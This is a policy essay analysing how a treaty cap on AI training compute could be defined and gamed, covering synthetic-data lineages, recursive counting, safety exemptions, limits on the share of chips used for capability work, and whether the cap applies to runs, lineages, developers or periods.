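Earlier models also affect later ones. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic accidentally trained an early version of Claude 4 on false statements generated by Claude 3, and that the new model made the same errors. If errors can pass from one model to another through text, useful abilities presumably can too.

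If all six steps count, the example model's total is 2.44 × 10^25 FLOP, almost two and a half times the cap. That total still excludes the compute used to train the verifier.

### A broad count with exemptions

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) proposed seven principles for cost and compute accounting, intended to make legal thresholds harder to game without discouraging safety work. The principles combine a broad count with exemptions for openly available resources and for work done only to reduce risk. They also call for an itemized report with separate figures for each activity, which would let a regulator that disagreed with one exclusion correct the total without starting again. One definition in the paper is worded to prevent loopholes in which several legal entities formally collaborate on a single model.

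Exempting open resources is reasonable because a developer often can't find out how much computation went into a model or dataset it downloads, and its competitors can use the same resource. But if the exemption covered resources the developer had published itself, the example developer could remove 9 × 10^24 FLOP from its total by releasing the teacher's weights. Releasing the synthetic data as well, which the EU's exclusion already rewards, would leave 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP. That would still exceed the cap, but a developer that planned for the exemption could move more of its computation into models it publishes.

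Limiting the exemption to resources published by someone else would help, although two companies could publish models for each other's benefit. Exempting only resources that were public before the treaty took effect would be harder to get around.

### Counting the whole causal history

Dalrymple (2023), in *Compute Thresholds*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposed a stricter rule with two thresholds. Inspectors must oversee any training run above the lower threshold, and runs above the higher one are forbidden by default. Both thresholds apply to all the computation in the run's causal history since September 2021. That history includes training any base model, any model that may have written some of the training data, the models behind those models, and so on.

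A reply under the post explains the recursion. If one run produces model X, a second fine-tunes X into model Y, and a third fine-tunes Y, then the first two runs both count against the limit for the third. If the three runs took 6 × 10^24, 3 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the third, though the smallest, would have a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and exceed a cap of 10^25.

A recursive count needs a place to stop. Under Dalrymple's rule, a developer has nothing further to trace if it starts from random numbers and from data that provably existed before September 2021. Dalrymple presumably chose that date because language models had written little of the text available then. The developer must also put the old data in random order, probably because choosing a good order could take a lot of computation.

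Aguirre (2025), in the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human, uses human involvement to limit which computation counts. The proposal defines a "compute causal graph", which contains every computation whose result, if changed, could have changed the model's output. Developers must assume that an earlier computation had an influence unless they have a clear reason to think otherwise. They can stop tracing an input where a person has made a "significant change" to it, and they can leave out trial models that they discarded on the basis of human judgment.

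The human cutoff would be easy to exploit. A company could pay editors to revise the teacher's text and argue that the changes were significant. It could also have an employee approve a program's ranking of trial models and call the result human judgment. A cutoff date is harder to manipulate, but it becomes more burdensome each year. By late 2026, a developer following Dalrymple's rule would have to trace five years of web pages, software and scientific papers, or do without them.

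### Why shared ancestors must count only once

A recursive total should count each ancestor's compute only once. Adding the model's own compute to the totals of all the models that contributed to it counts an ancestor twice when two of those models share it, because the ancestor's compute is already in both totals.

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, uses another 10^24 to make each of three specialized versions, and merges them. Adding the three versions' totals counts the base three times and gives 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the example cap. But the developer performed only 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the cap. For merged models, Erben and colleagues recommend counting the shared base once and then adding the compute unique to each version.

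The same problem arises when models are connected through data. Suppose the example developer trained its verifier on 2 trillion of the tokens that the teacher generated, which took 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The teacher then contributes to the example model through both the synthetic data and the verifier.

| Computation | FLOP | Times included when totals are added |
|---|---|---|
| Example model's pre-training and reinforcement learning | 1.14 × 10^25 | 1 |
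| Training the verifier | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1 |
| Writing the synthetic data | 4 × 10^24 | 2 |
| Training the teacher | 9 × 10^24 | 2 |
| **Total, counting each computation once** | **2.56 × 10^25** | |
| **Total, adding the models' totals** | **3.86 × 10^25** | |

The error can grow quickly over several generations. If each new model takes both its starting weights and some of its training text from the model before, simple addition counts the first model's training twice after one generation, four times after two, and 32 times after five.

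The correct method is to list every distinct computation in the model's history and add up the list:

**total = the sum of the compute of each distinct run, however many routes lead to it**

Developers would therefore have to report more than a total for each model, because two models' totals don't show which runs are counted in both. A treaty body could give every run an identification number and list the runs behind each model. The documentation method in *Model Maps* would suit such a register, since the map for one model can incorporate an existing map for another. Each developer would describe its own work and link to the records of the models it used.

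Shared ancestors are common in practice. Hong and colleagues mapped the history of OLMo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and found 681 models, datasets and other items joined by 1,357 links. There are more links than items, so some items must have more than one link leading towards OLMo 3. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) traced 83 popular post-training datasets back to their sources and found similar overlaps. One of these datasets, open-instruct-v1, had taken in the same material by more than one route, which made 46% of its examples redundant.

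The rule that an ancestor counts only once applies within a single model's total. If the teacher helps to make five models, its training counts in full toward each. If its compute were divided among the five instead, a developer could reduce an important model's share by training a few trivial models on the same teacher's text.

### Poor records and unknown histories

Hong and colleagues recorded 2,778 dependencies for 15 model families by hand, some of them nine steps removed from the final model. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) presents ModSleuth, an AI system built to do this tracing. For four releases with unusually good public documentation, ModSleuth found 1,060 dependencies in chains of up to eight steps, including some that the models' developers didn't know about.

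These are minimum figures, because ModSleuth can find only what someone has written down. Adhikesaven and colleagues point out that filtering data or generating it with another model leaves little or no trace in the final weights. An inspector with the finished model but no records could not reconstruct its history. Li and colleagues found information about datasets scattered across papers, project pages and blogs, rarely in a standard format.

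Under a recursive cap, a developer that had lost its records, or never kept any, would have an advantage because it would report a lower total than one that had documented every source. A treaty could reverse this incentive by assigning undocumented inputs a high default value, which the developer could reduce by supplying evidence. The default would be harsh on small developers who had used old datasets in good faith, so it would probably have to apply only to material created after the treaty took effect.

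Better records seem feasible for new work. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, many large companies already log how much computing each project uses. The industry lacks a common standard for these records, like those for money or carbon emissions.

Even with perfect records, a strict recursive count would include the full training compute of models that had only a small influence on the final one. SmolLM3, an open model, was trained partly on a dataset called FineMath. Adhikesaven and colleagues traced FineMath to a classifier, a program that sorts text, whose training had relied on one of Meta's Llama models. A strict recursive count would add all of that Llama model's training compute to SmolLM3's total. If it was Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, any model trained on FineMath would count as using about four times the compute allowed by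 the example cap, however small its own training run.

A strict recursive rule counts every helper model's training in full. This avoids the attribution problem that Erben and colleagues raise, but it treats a model that sorted a few web pages the same as one that wrote the whole training set. Exempting open resources would remove Llama from SmolLM3's total, but it would also exempt open models that had contributed far more. A better compromise might be to ignore helpers that handled only a very small share of the training data, with a single limit on their combined share so that a developer couldn't split a large contribution among many of them.

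### Research that serves many models

A model's causal history, taken literally, includes every experiment from which its developer learned how to build it. If all of a company's experiments counted in full toward each model they informed, every new model, even a small one, would eventually exceed the cap.

Adhikesaven and colleagues distinguish between direct and indirect dependencies, which could help decide what to count. They call a dependency direct if it affects the model's training or weights, as a base model, a data generator or a filter does. The models and data behind a direct dependency are direct dependencies too. Indirect dependencies, such as models used for evaluation and experiments that test the effect of removing one component, influence the developer's decisions without entering training.

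A treaty could count direct dependencies recursively and leave indirect ones to a separate limit on research. It would count the example model's teacher and verifier, but it would count a failed experiment only if the experiment's weights or outputs later went into training. This would be less complete than Dalrymple's rule, but it would close most of the gaps in a narrow count, and nobody would have to decide which model an idea belongs to.

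### Whether to exempt safety work

Casper, Bailey and Schreier would exempt work done only to reduce risk, because counting it would give developers a reason to do less of it. This matters more under a cap than under the laws they were writing about. Under a cap, every operation used for safety is one the developer can't use to make the model more capable, so a company near the limit might cut its safety training first.

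Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions. They argue that safety techniques are often hard to distinguish from techniques that improve capabilities, and that the same technique can improve both safety and capabilities. One example from their study is direct preference optimisation. In one comparison, Tülu 405B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, averaged 61.2 across a set of tests with this training and 58.2 without it. A developer could describe the training as making the model more helpful or safer, and both descriptions might be accurate.

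The word "only" in the exemption is meant to exclude such cases, but applying it would depend heavily on the developer's account of its own motives. Suppose the example developer's verifier checked rollouts for harmful content as well as for correct answers. Relabelling the whole reinforcement-learning stage as safety work would remove 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP from the total, which would bring the model below the cap under some narrower counting rules.

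Counting safety training toward the cap may also leave developers with only slightly less compute for other training. Erben and colleagues estimate that the preference training for Tülu 405B took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model. If most safety training takes this little compute, a developer would gain almost no room under the cap by skipping it. That could change if safety training came to use reinforcement learning at a much larger scale.

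Evaluations and red-teaming are easier to exempt, as the European Commission does, because they need not change the model. An inspector could check whether their results went back into training, which is a more factual question than why the developer did the work. For safety training that does change the weights, a treaty could provide a small fixed allowance on top of the cap. With a 2% allowance, a developer that relabelled ordinary training as safety work could gain at most 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

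## The view that a developer's chip time should be limited instead

Both narrow and broad counts require deciding which operations belong to which model. Some researchers would avoid that question by limiting how much of a developer's chip time goes into making AI more capable. Chip time would count the same whether it was spent pre-training a model, generating rollouts or running an experiment that failed.

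### Why chips are easier to count than models

A chip is a physical object, and making, selling, installing and powering it all leave records. What counts as part of a model depends on definitions, so two people who agree on every fact about the example model can still disagree about whether its total is under 10^25 FLOP or almost 2.5 times that. All six steps together take about 17 million hours on H100s, assuming each runs at 40% utilization. An inspector could check those hours without deciding whether the teacher is part of the final model.

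*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic has called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Even outsiders can make rough inventories of developers' compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* presents estimates of the computing capacity that five leading developers use, and Epoch AI already tracked chip sales and owners. Tracking ownership alone would not be enough for a treaty, because some developers mainly rent their chips from other companies.

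A limit on chip time would also restrict research that a cap on training runs does not. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that delaying only training runs creates a "software overhang", a stock of better methods that a developer has found but not yet used. When officials approve a large run, the developer can use all of these methods in it at once. Until then, a rival could steal them.

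### How little research compute goes to final runs

The overhang could be large, because companies spend most of their research compute on things other than final training runs. Denain and Wu estimated for Epoch AI that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute budget of about $5 billion, 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.

The two Chinese companies disclosed their R&D spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu worked out the cost of the final runs separately, from the number of operations that each released model took:

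**cost = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour**

Denain and Wu assumed a utilization of 15% to 35% for pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. At 25% utilization and $2 per hour, the example model's pre-training would cost about $16 million. Companies pay for research some months before they release a model, so Denain and Wu compared each company's spending with the models it released one quarter later.

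The results are rough. MiniMax's share would fall to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research on those models. Z.ai's disclosed figure includes only the services it bought from other companies, so its real share may be lower than 12.3%. The article's main text gives a utilization of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, but its appendix gives 1% to 10%.

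These are also shares of spending, not of operations. If OpenAI's final runs had twice the utilization of its other research, they would still have accounted for only about 17.5% of the operations.

A cap on final runs would therefore not limit most research compute. OpenAI could have halved every final run in 2024 and moved the money into experiments, which would have made its experimental budget about 5% larger. The methods it found in those experiments would then have made its smaller models stronger.

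Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with most of it going to R&D and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself, but Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after accounting for growth in research compute.

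A limit on final runs still has some use. A company can discover better methods in small experiments, but it has to train a model to benefit from them, and a cap limits how large that model can be. The spending figures are a good reason to limit research compute as well, but a weaker reason to drop the cap.

### Dean and Larsen's proposal

The most detailed plan for limiting chip time is *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published in November by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The plan begins with disclosure, which would be useful even without a limit.

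Each company first logs everything that runs on its chips, measured in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). For a research job, the log records who owns it, what type of chip it uses, when it runs, and its code and data. It also records which AI agent started the job, if one did, and which further jobs it started. For customer work, the log records the model, the number of tokens and whether the results feed back into training.

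The company then converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and sorts the jobs into capability work and other work. Dean and Larsen would have AI systems do some of the sorting and people do the rest. Capability work includes training more capable models, experiments to improve algorithms, generating or filtering data, and any internal inference that supports these. All six steps in making the example model would count as capability work. The company also estimates how much of its hardware is idle.

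The developer publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, its conversion ratios and an estimate of its errors. It also describes about 30 projects that it classed as other work, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. An outside auditor checks the disclosure. Dean and Larsen would first include the disclosure in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, and later move it to a document with heavier penalties for false statements, such as a company's financial reports.

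Once the disclosures are reliable, the company holds capability work to a set share of its compute. Dean and Larsen illustrate the change with a hypothetical company:

| Use of compute | Without a limit | With a limit of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer work that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer work | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
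| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The limit applies to the first two rows together, so a company cannot escape it by collecting training data from its customers' conversations.

On the group's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a stricter limit of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. The term refers to a period when AI systems that do AI research rapidly improve their successors. Larsen and Dean call the delay "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable, such as MIRI's proposed international agreement.

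Another forecast suggests that a large cut would slow research considerably, though by less than the size of the cut. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that a tenfold cut in R&D compute would make progress about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. In its model, capability builds up over time:

**growth in capability per year = training operations per year × software efficiency**

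A tenfold cut at first reduces this growth tenfold, but the pace partly recovers because the company keeps its existing models and continues to improve its software. Going from 66% to 15% is a 4.4-fold cut, which would slow progress about threefold if the same relationship holds for smaller cuts. Six months of progress would then take eighteen months, a delay of one year.

There is also evidence that some research needs little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the improvements that took significant resources, the compute used doubled each year, but Barnett still doubted that compute caps alone would do much to slow innovation.

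### What counts as capability work

Limiting a developer's chip time avoids the need to decide which computation belongs to a particular model, but it requires distinguishing capability work from everything else. Dean and Larsen concede that it is "hard to give a crisp definition" of capability work. They would count any work that has some positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They argue that the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't get large gains in capability from work it has classed as something else.

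*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three tests for a definition. Restricting the work it covers must slow progress substantially, companies must not be able to escape it by redescribing their projects, and reasonable experts must mostly agree on how to apply it. Westover and Sheffield don't think a definition can identify exactly which work will improve capabilities. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress.

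They also point out that counting everything an AI company does is a simple definition that passes all three tests. They prefer a narrower one so that companies can keep working on safety and serving the public. If the narrower definition proves too hard to apply, they suggest removing the exclusions for narrow safety work or product development.

The dispute over safety exemptions in a per-model count therefore comes back in another form, and a strict limit makes it worse. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that figure from the company's own estimate for one week in 2026. With so little safety work, misclassifying some of it hardly changes the capability share. In Dean and Larsen's example, however, other research grows from 4% to 11% of all compute. If half of that 11% were capability work, the true capability share would be about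 25% instead of 20%. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects more broadly that limits on inputs such as compute are easy to measure and agree to but seem "fairly easy to game". Dean and Larsen also worry about misclassification, although they think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

Overlap between safety and capability research also affects whether fixed shares are a good idea. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) modelled a company that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, committing to fixed shares before anyone knew which safety methods would work had little downside, unless the safety work also advanced capabilities.

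An earlier plan, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), avoids having to judge what research is for. It suggested that a company should, for example, give at least 70% of its compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research whose code and results it publishes, with limited exceptions. That leaves 5% for everything else. A company could still call capability research safety work, but it would then have to hand most of the results to its competitors. An auditor can more easily check whether a company has published its research than whether that research is about safety. The drawback for a treaty is that useful capability research, once published, would help developers in every country.

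### A fixed share of a growing fleet

A percentage limit lets a company do more research whenever it acquires more chips. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, finds that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. If a company's computing capacity grew as fast as Anthropic's spending, 15% of it would exceed 66% of its original capacity after about 13 months. At OpenAI's rate, this would take about 16 months. Spending is only a rough guide to capacity, but a fixed share would probably not keep research below today's level for long.

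The limit would still leave the company behind where it would otherwise have been. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which the length of tasks that AI can complete grows in proportion to the growth rate of compute. By that reasoning, a one-time cut to a fixed share of compute delays progress, which then returns to its old speed. The model assumes that algorithms improve only as fast as experimental compute allows, so it rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

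In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean (posting as elifland and romeo) also expect the main benefit of a cap to come early. They would ideally combine it with a rule that AI research may use only models that are several months old, and they expect the rule to do more than the cap in the long term.

A percentage limit would also be harder on a new company with no customers, which would have to leave most of its chips unused or rent them out, while a large company could meet the limit by serving more users. If idle chips count toward the total, as they do in Dean and Larsen's example, a rich company could rent chips it didn't need in order to raise its limit. Under a 15% limit, every 100 idle chips would allow it to use 15 more for capability research. Leaving idle chips out of the total would prevent this.

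A share also does not limit the size of any one model. A company with 100,000 H100s could devote its whole 15% allowance for a year to a single project. At 40% utilization, that would be about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, 19 times the cap in the example. A government that wants to prevent models above a certain size would still need a limit on each model, and would still face all the difficulties of counting compute toward it.

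An absolute limit on research compute would at least prevent a company from doing more research by buying more chips. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard cap on the total compute a company uses for R&D. Officials could raise the cap at a pace they chose, but they would still have to decide what counts as research. The limit would also have to reach well beyond the best-known companies, because the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

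## Whether the cap applies to a run, a lineage, a developer or a period

A cap on training compute usually applies to a model, while a limit on chip time applies to a company over a period. Drafters have to choose whether to apply the cap to a run, a lineage, a developer or a period, because a cap of 10^25 FLOP per training run allows far more training than the same cap per company.

### The four units

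A run is one training process, from start to end. It takes place on particular chips between particular dates, so inspectors can examine the plan beforehand, watch the work and halt it. The scaling laws that link compute to capability also describe individual runs.

A lineage is a model together with the earlier models that supplied its weights. A cap on lineages limits all the training behind the current weights, however many runs it took. The argument for this unit is that each run builds on the weights from earlier runs, so a developer can stop and restart training without losing progress. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes a developer that has a model below a threshold and wants a better one. Training a new model from scratch would cross the threshold. Training the old model further might produce an equally capable model without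 crossing it, unless the law adds the two amounts of compute together. Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* avoids this problem by proposing a hard cap on all the computation "that goes into a neural network".

A cap on developers counts everything a company trains, so the company gains nothing by moving work between its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Their argument is about who should have legal duties and doesn't settle how much anyone may train. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, say policymakers may prefer to regulate developers or "model families" because two models that differ only by a little fine-tuning usually behave alike, and applying every requirement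 to both may waste effort. The compute allocation requirements that Lifland and colleagues propose also apply to companies.

A cap on a period limits how much training takes place in, say, a year. It must also specify whose training it limits, such as a company's or a country's. Its main advantage is that it controls the pace of development. It also renews a developer's allowance each period. Without that renewal, a company that trained one large model in its first year under the treaty would have almost nothing left for the rest of its existence.

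### One project split four ways

Suppose a developer wants to do 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, and divides the work into four stages of 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Each stage is 10% below the cap and would take about 26 days on 10,000 H100s at 40% utilization.

In the table below, "developer" means everything that one legally separate company has trained since the treaty took effect, and "calendar year" means everything it trained from January through December. All the work falls within one year except in the last split. Any figure above 10^25 exceeds the cap.

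| How the developer arranges the work | Run | Lineage | Developer | Calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages in sequence on the same weights | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Four parallel branches, later merged | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 after merging | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| In sequence, one stage by each of four affiliated firms | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^24 per firm | 9 × 10^24 per firm |
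| In sequence, two stages in each of two years | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^25 per year |
| For comparison: four unrelated models | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 per model | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 |

A cap on runs would permit every arrangement. A cap on developers would catch three of the four splits, but it would also prohibit four unrelated models that are each within the limit. Only a cap on lineages would count the full amount of compute in all four splits and still permit the unrelated models. If the aim is to limit how much training goes into any one model, the lineage is the right unit. Officials could still inspect and approve one run at a time, provided they check each run against the compute its lineage has left under the cap.

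In the row for merged branches, each branch counts as a separate lineage of 9 × 10^24 FLOP until the developer merges them. A lineage rule therefore has to treat the merger itself as the breach, even though merging takes hardly any computation. The figure of 3.6 × 10^25 also assumes that the rule for merged weights counts all four branches in full. This may be somewhat harsh, because four merged branches are probably less capable than one model trained four times as long.

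### How the draft treaty would treat the example

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets its limits per training run, and none of its 15 articles provides for adding successive runs together. Its limits, multiplied by ten for comparison with the example, become 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^24 FLOP for a post-training run, with official approval needed for any run above 10^23 FLOP.

Whether stages done in sequence are lawful depends on whether the post-training limit covers new models, and the draft's text and commentary differ on this. If it does, only the first stage is lawful, because each of the other three is nine times too large. If the limit covers only models that predate the treaty, all four stages are lawful.

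Other readings are possible. The developer could argue that all four stages are pre-training, which the draft describes as coming before any adaptation to a particular task. An inspector could answer that four stages on one set of weights are a single "computational process", and so a single run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The commentator Zvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, noticed a similar weakness in a version of California's vetoed bill and suggested making clear that "fine-tuning" included further training in the style of pre-training.

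Even the strictest reading that treats the stages as separate leaves a gap, because the post-training limit also applies to one run at a time. After a first stage of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, 27 post-training runs of 10^24 FLOP each would bring the model's total to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The draft is weakest on parallel branches. Each branch starts from untrained weights, so its training is pre-training and is within the limit. Merging the branches is probably not a training run, so the merged model would be lawful. Article II requires a process that optimizes a model's parameters by a search or learning method, and simply averaging the weights of four models involves neither.

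Article IV of the draft binds everyone within a party's jurisdiction, but it applies the cap to each run separately and specifies no period. Spreading training across four affiliated firms or two accounting years would therefore make no difference.

Two other articles deal with avoidance. Article V prohibits states from breaking up clusters of chips to escape monitoring. Article VIII restricts research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". But neither would stop a developer from using ordinary methods in four lawful runs.

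The approval procedure gives more protection. Each stage uses far more than 10^23 FLOP, so it would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. The developer does not have to say in its application how much training the starting weights have already had, but the treaty's technical body can request further documents and copies of trained models. Inspectors could probably work out that the four stages belong together, and either country could then refuse approval.

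A written rule would still be better than relying on refusals. Without one, an honest developer can't know in advance how much further it may train a model, and an inspector from a rival country could block a legitimate update by calling it part of a split training run.

### Carrying a lineage's total forward

The simplest remedy is to make every model's total include the training of the weights it started from:

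**new total = total already behind the starting weights + compute of the new run**

A merged model's starting total would include each distinct earlier run once. In the example, the first stage would leave 10^24 FLOP of the lineage's allowance, so the developer could not lawfully begin another stage of 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The rule should apply to weights reused in whole or in part, because developers can also enlarge a trained model by adding new parameters and training it further. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this technique, called model expansion, saves 20% to 76% of the compute.

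The EU guidelines and SB 53 already add a developer's later training to its earlier total. Pistillo and Villalobos read California's vetoed SB 1047 as counting fine-tuning only if the starting model was above 10^26 operations. On that reading, a developer could have started just below that level and added as much training as it liked.

Another provision in a version of SB 1047, quoted by Zvi, stopped treating a fine-tuned model as a "derivative" of the original once the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original's compute. That makes sense as a rule about responsibility, since someone who does that much further training should answer for the result. In a treaty, the provision would be dangerous if it also reset the compute total, because a developer could then escape the cap by training more. The original model's compute should still count toward the cap even when responsibility for the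 model passes to someone else.

The main drawback of carrying totals forward is that a total can never fall. Llama 3.1 405B, at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, is already at four times the example cap, so nobody could lawfully train it further, even to correct an error or remove a dangerous ability. Newer models would reach the same point later. If only operations that change the weights count, the example model has used 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP and could be trained on about 1.3 trillion more tokens. After that, the developer would have to leave the model as it is or train a replacement from scratch, which would start with a new total. Repeating the early training would use more chips and electricity without making the resulting model any safer.

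One way to keep old models usable is to ignore small additions. Pistillo and Villalobos would count later training only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate". They derive the figure from a scaling law in which loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.15. Since measured loss varies by about 1% anyway, they look for an improvement of 2%, which is large enough to be confident that it is real. The compute needed, as a multiple of the original, is:

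**0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144**

That is a 14.4% increase, which they round up to 15%. The exemption would spare regulators from tracking many trivial changes. At the end of 2024, the website Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Llama.

Pistillo and Villalobos wrote about thresholds for disclosure, and their exemption would work badly under a cap because the models furthest over the cap would get the largest allowances. A model at 10^25 FLOP could grow to 1.15 × 10^25, while Llama 3.1 405B could receive another 6 × 10^24, most of what the example model's entire pre-training takes.

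The words "in the aggregate" are also essential. If each addition were tested separately against 15% of the latest total, ten additions of 14% could all pass and multiply a model's compute by 3.7. Small additions aren't always harmless, either. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a training method that greatly improved a language model using only 0.1% to 1% of its pre-training compute.

A fixed allowance would be safer than a percentage. The treaty could let anyone who starts from a model at or above the cap add at most 10^24 FLOP across all later runs. This is the draft treaty's post-training limit, scaled to the example and applied cumulatively. Each line of descent would have its own allowance, so one company's fine-tuning of Llama would not use up another's. The allowance would also run out eventually. The treaty could instead renew a much smaller amount every year, perhaps 10^23 FLOP, but old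 models could then grow by 1% of the cap annually.

### Adding up affiliates and partners

Once the compute total is carried over with the model's weights, it doesn't matter which company performs each stage of training. Affiliates are a problem mainly for caps that apply per developer or per period, because four sister companies would have four separate allowances unless their compute were counted together.

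California's SB 53 combines affiliates' revenue but apparently not their compute, according to the definitions reproduced by Counsel Stack. The law defines an affiliate as a person who controls another, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. The test for whether a company is large enough to have the heaviest duties includes its affiliates' revenue for the preceding calendar year, but the definition of a frontier developer mentions only the computing power that "the person" used. A treaty could apply the affiliate definition to compute as well, which would change the third row of the table from 9 × 10^24 FLOP per firm to 3.6 × 10^25 for the group.

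Unrelated companies can also divide up a project. Casper and colleagues would treat several legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer, including when the partners pass a half-finished model between them by publishing its weights. Their definition requires a formal agreement, so it would not cover companies that expect to build on each other's releases without one. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that crowdsourced projects need more detailed rules.

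Casper and colleagues suggest still counting anything that the developer itself released shortly before the new project began, for example within six months, so that a company can't exempt its own half-finished model by publishing it. Under a cap, a company might well wait seven months to get another 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Waiting wouldn't help under a lineage total, which has no such time limit.

Courts could deal with some artificial arrangements case by case. The National Law Review reports that the California AI safety bill would have let courts disregard corporate formalities and hold related businesses jointly liable if the businesses had structured themselves in a way that unreasonably avoided liability. The draft treaty has no comparable court, so its parties would need a definition that inspectors could apply on their own.

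Pooling affiliates' compute also has drawbacks. A holding company might own a bank and a drug maker that train unrelated models and know nothing of each other's work, yet the two would have to share one allowance and exchange records. Two developers that were each within the limit could exceed it by merging.

State ownership would be a bigger difficulty in a treaty between the United States and China, because a test of common control could count all the companies a government controls as one developer. Exempting state-owned companies from pooling would avoid that, but it would let a government spread a national project across as many companies as it liked. Neither option is satisfactory, which is another reason to put the main limit on lineages.

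### Rolling periods

Splitting the stages in the table evenly over two calendar years does not bring the developer under the cap, because each year still contains 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A smaller project could stay under the cap this way. A company with 10,000 H100s could complete one stage of 9 × 10^24 FLOP in December and another in January, performing 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in less than two months but only half of that in each calendar year. It would not have to stop between the stages, because the compute used before and after New Year would count toward different years even in one continuous run.

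A rolling period removes this advantage by limiting the total in any 12 consecutive months. The Schengen area similarly allows many short-term visitors 90 days in any 180-day period. On every day of a training run, the developer would add up its operations over the previous year, and by late January the two stages would exceed the cap.

The drawbacks of a rolling 12-month cap are mostly administrative. Developers would need daily records instead of one annual account, and correcting an old entry could change whether a developer met the cap in any 12-month period that includes it. Planning would also be harder, because the amount of training compute a company could use in June would depend on how much it used the previous summer.

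A rolling period does not limit the total compute used to train a model. A developer that trained the same weights for 9 × 10^24 FLOP once a year would reach 3.6 × 10^25 by the fourth stage without ever breaking a 12-month limit of 10^25. That limit would also allow a developer only about one large model a year. Raising it to 5 × 10^25 would make room for several, but the developer could put all of it into one. A treaty meant to control both the pace of development and the total compute behind each model would need a rolling limit on each developer and a separate cap on each lineage.

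### A ban on splitting to avoid the cap

Rules for adding up compute cover only the arrangements that their drafters foresaw. A general ban on dividing work to avoid the cap could cover others. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls splitting a training run in this way "compute structuring", a term that recalls the crime of structuring in American banking law.

Banks in the United States must report cash transactions above $10,000. A customer who splits $36,000 into four deposits of $9,000 to avoid the report commits the offence of structuring, even if the money is legitimate. Banks must also add up all the cash deposits they know a customer made in one day, whatever the customer intended. The law therefore covers the common case with an automatic rule and the rest with an offence based on intent.

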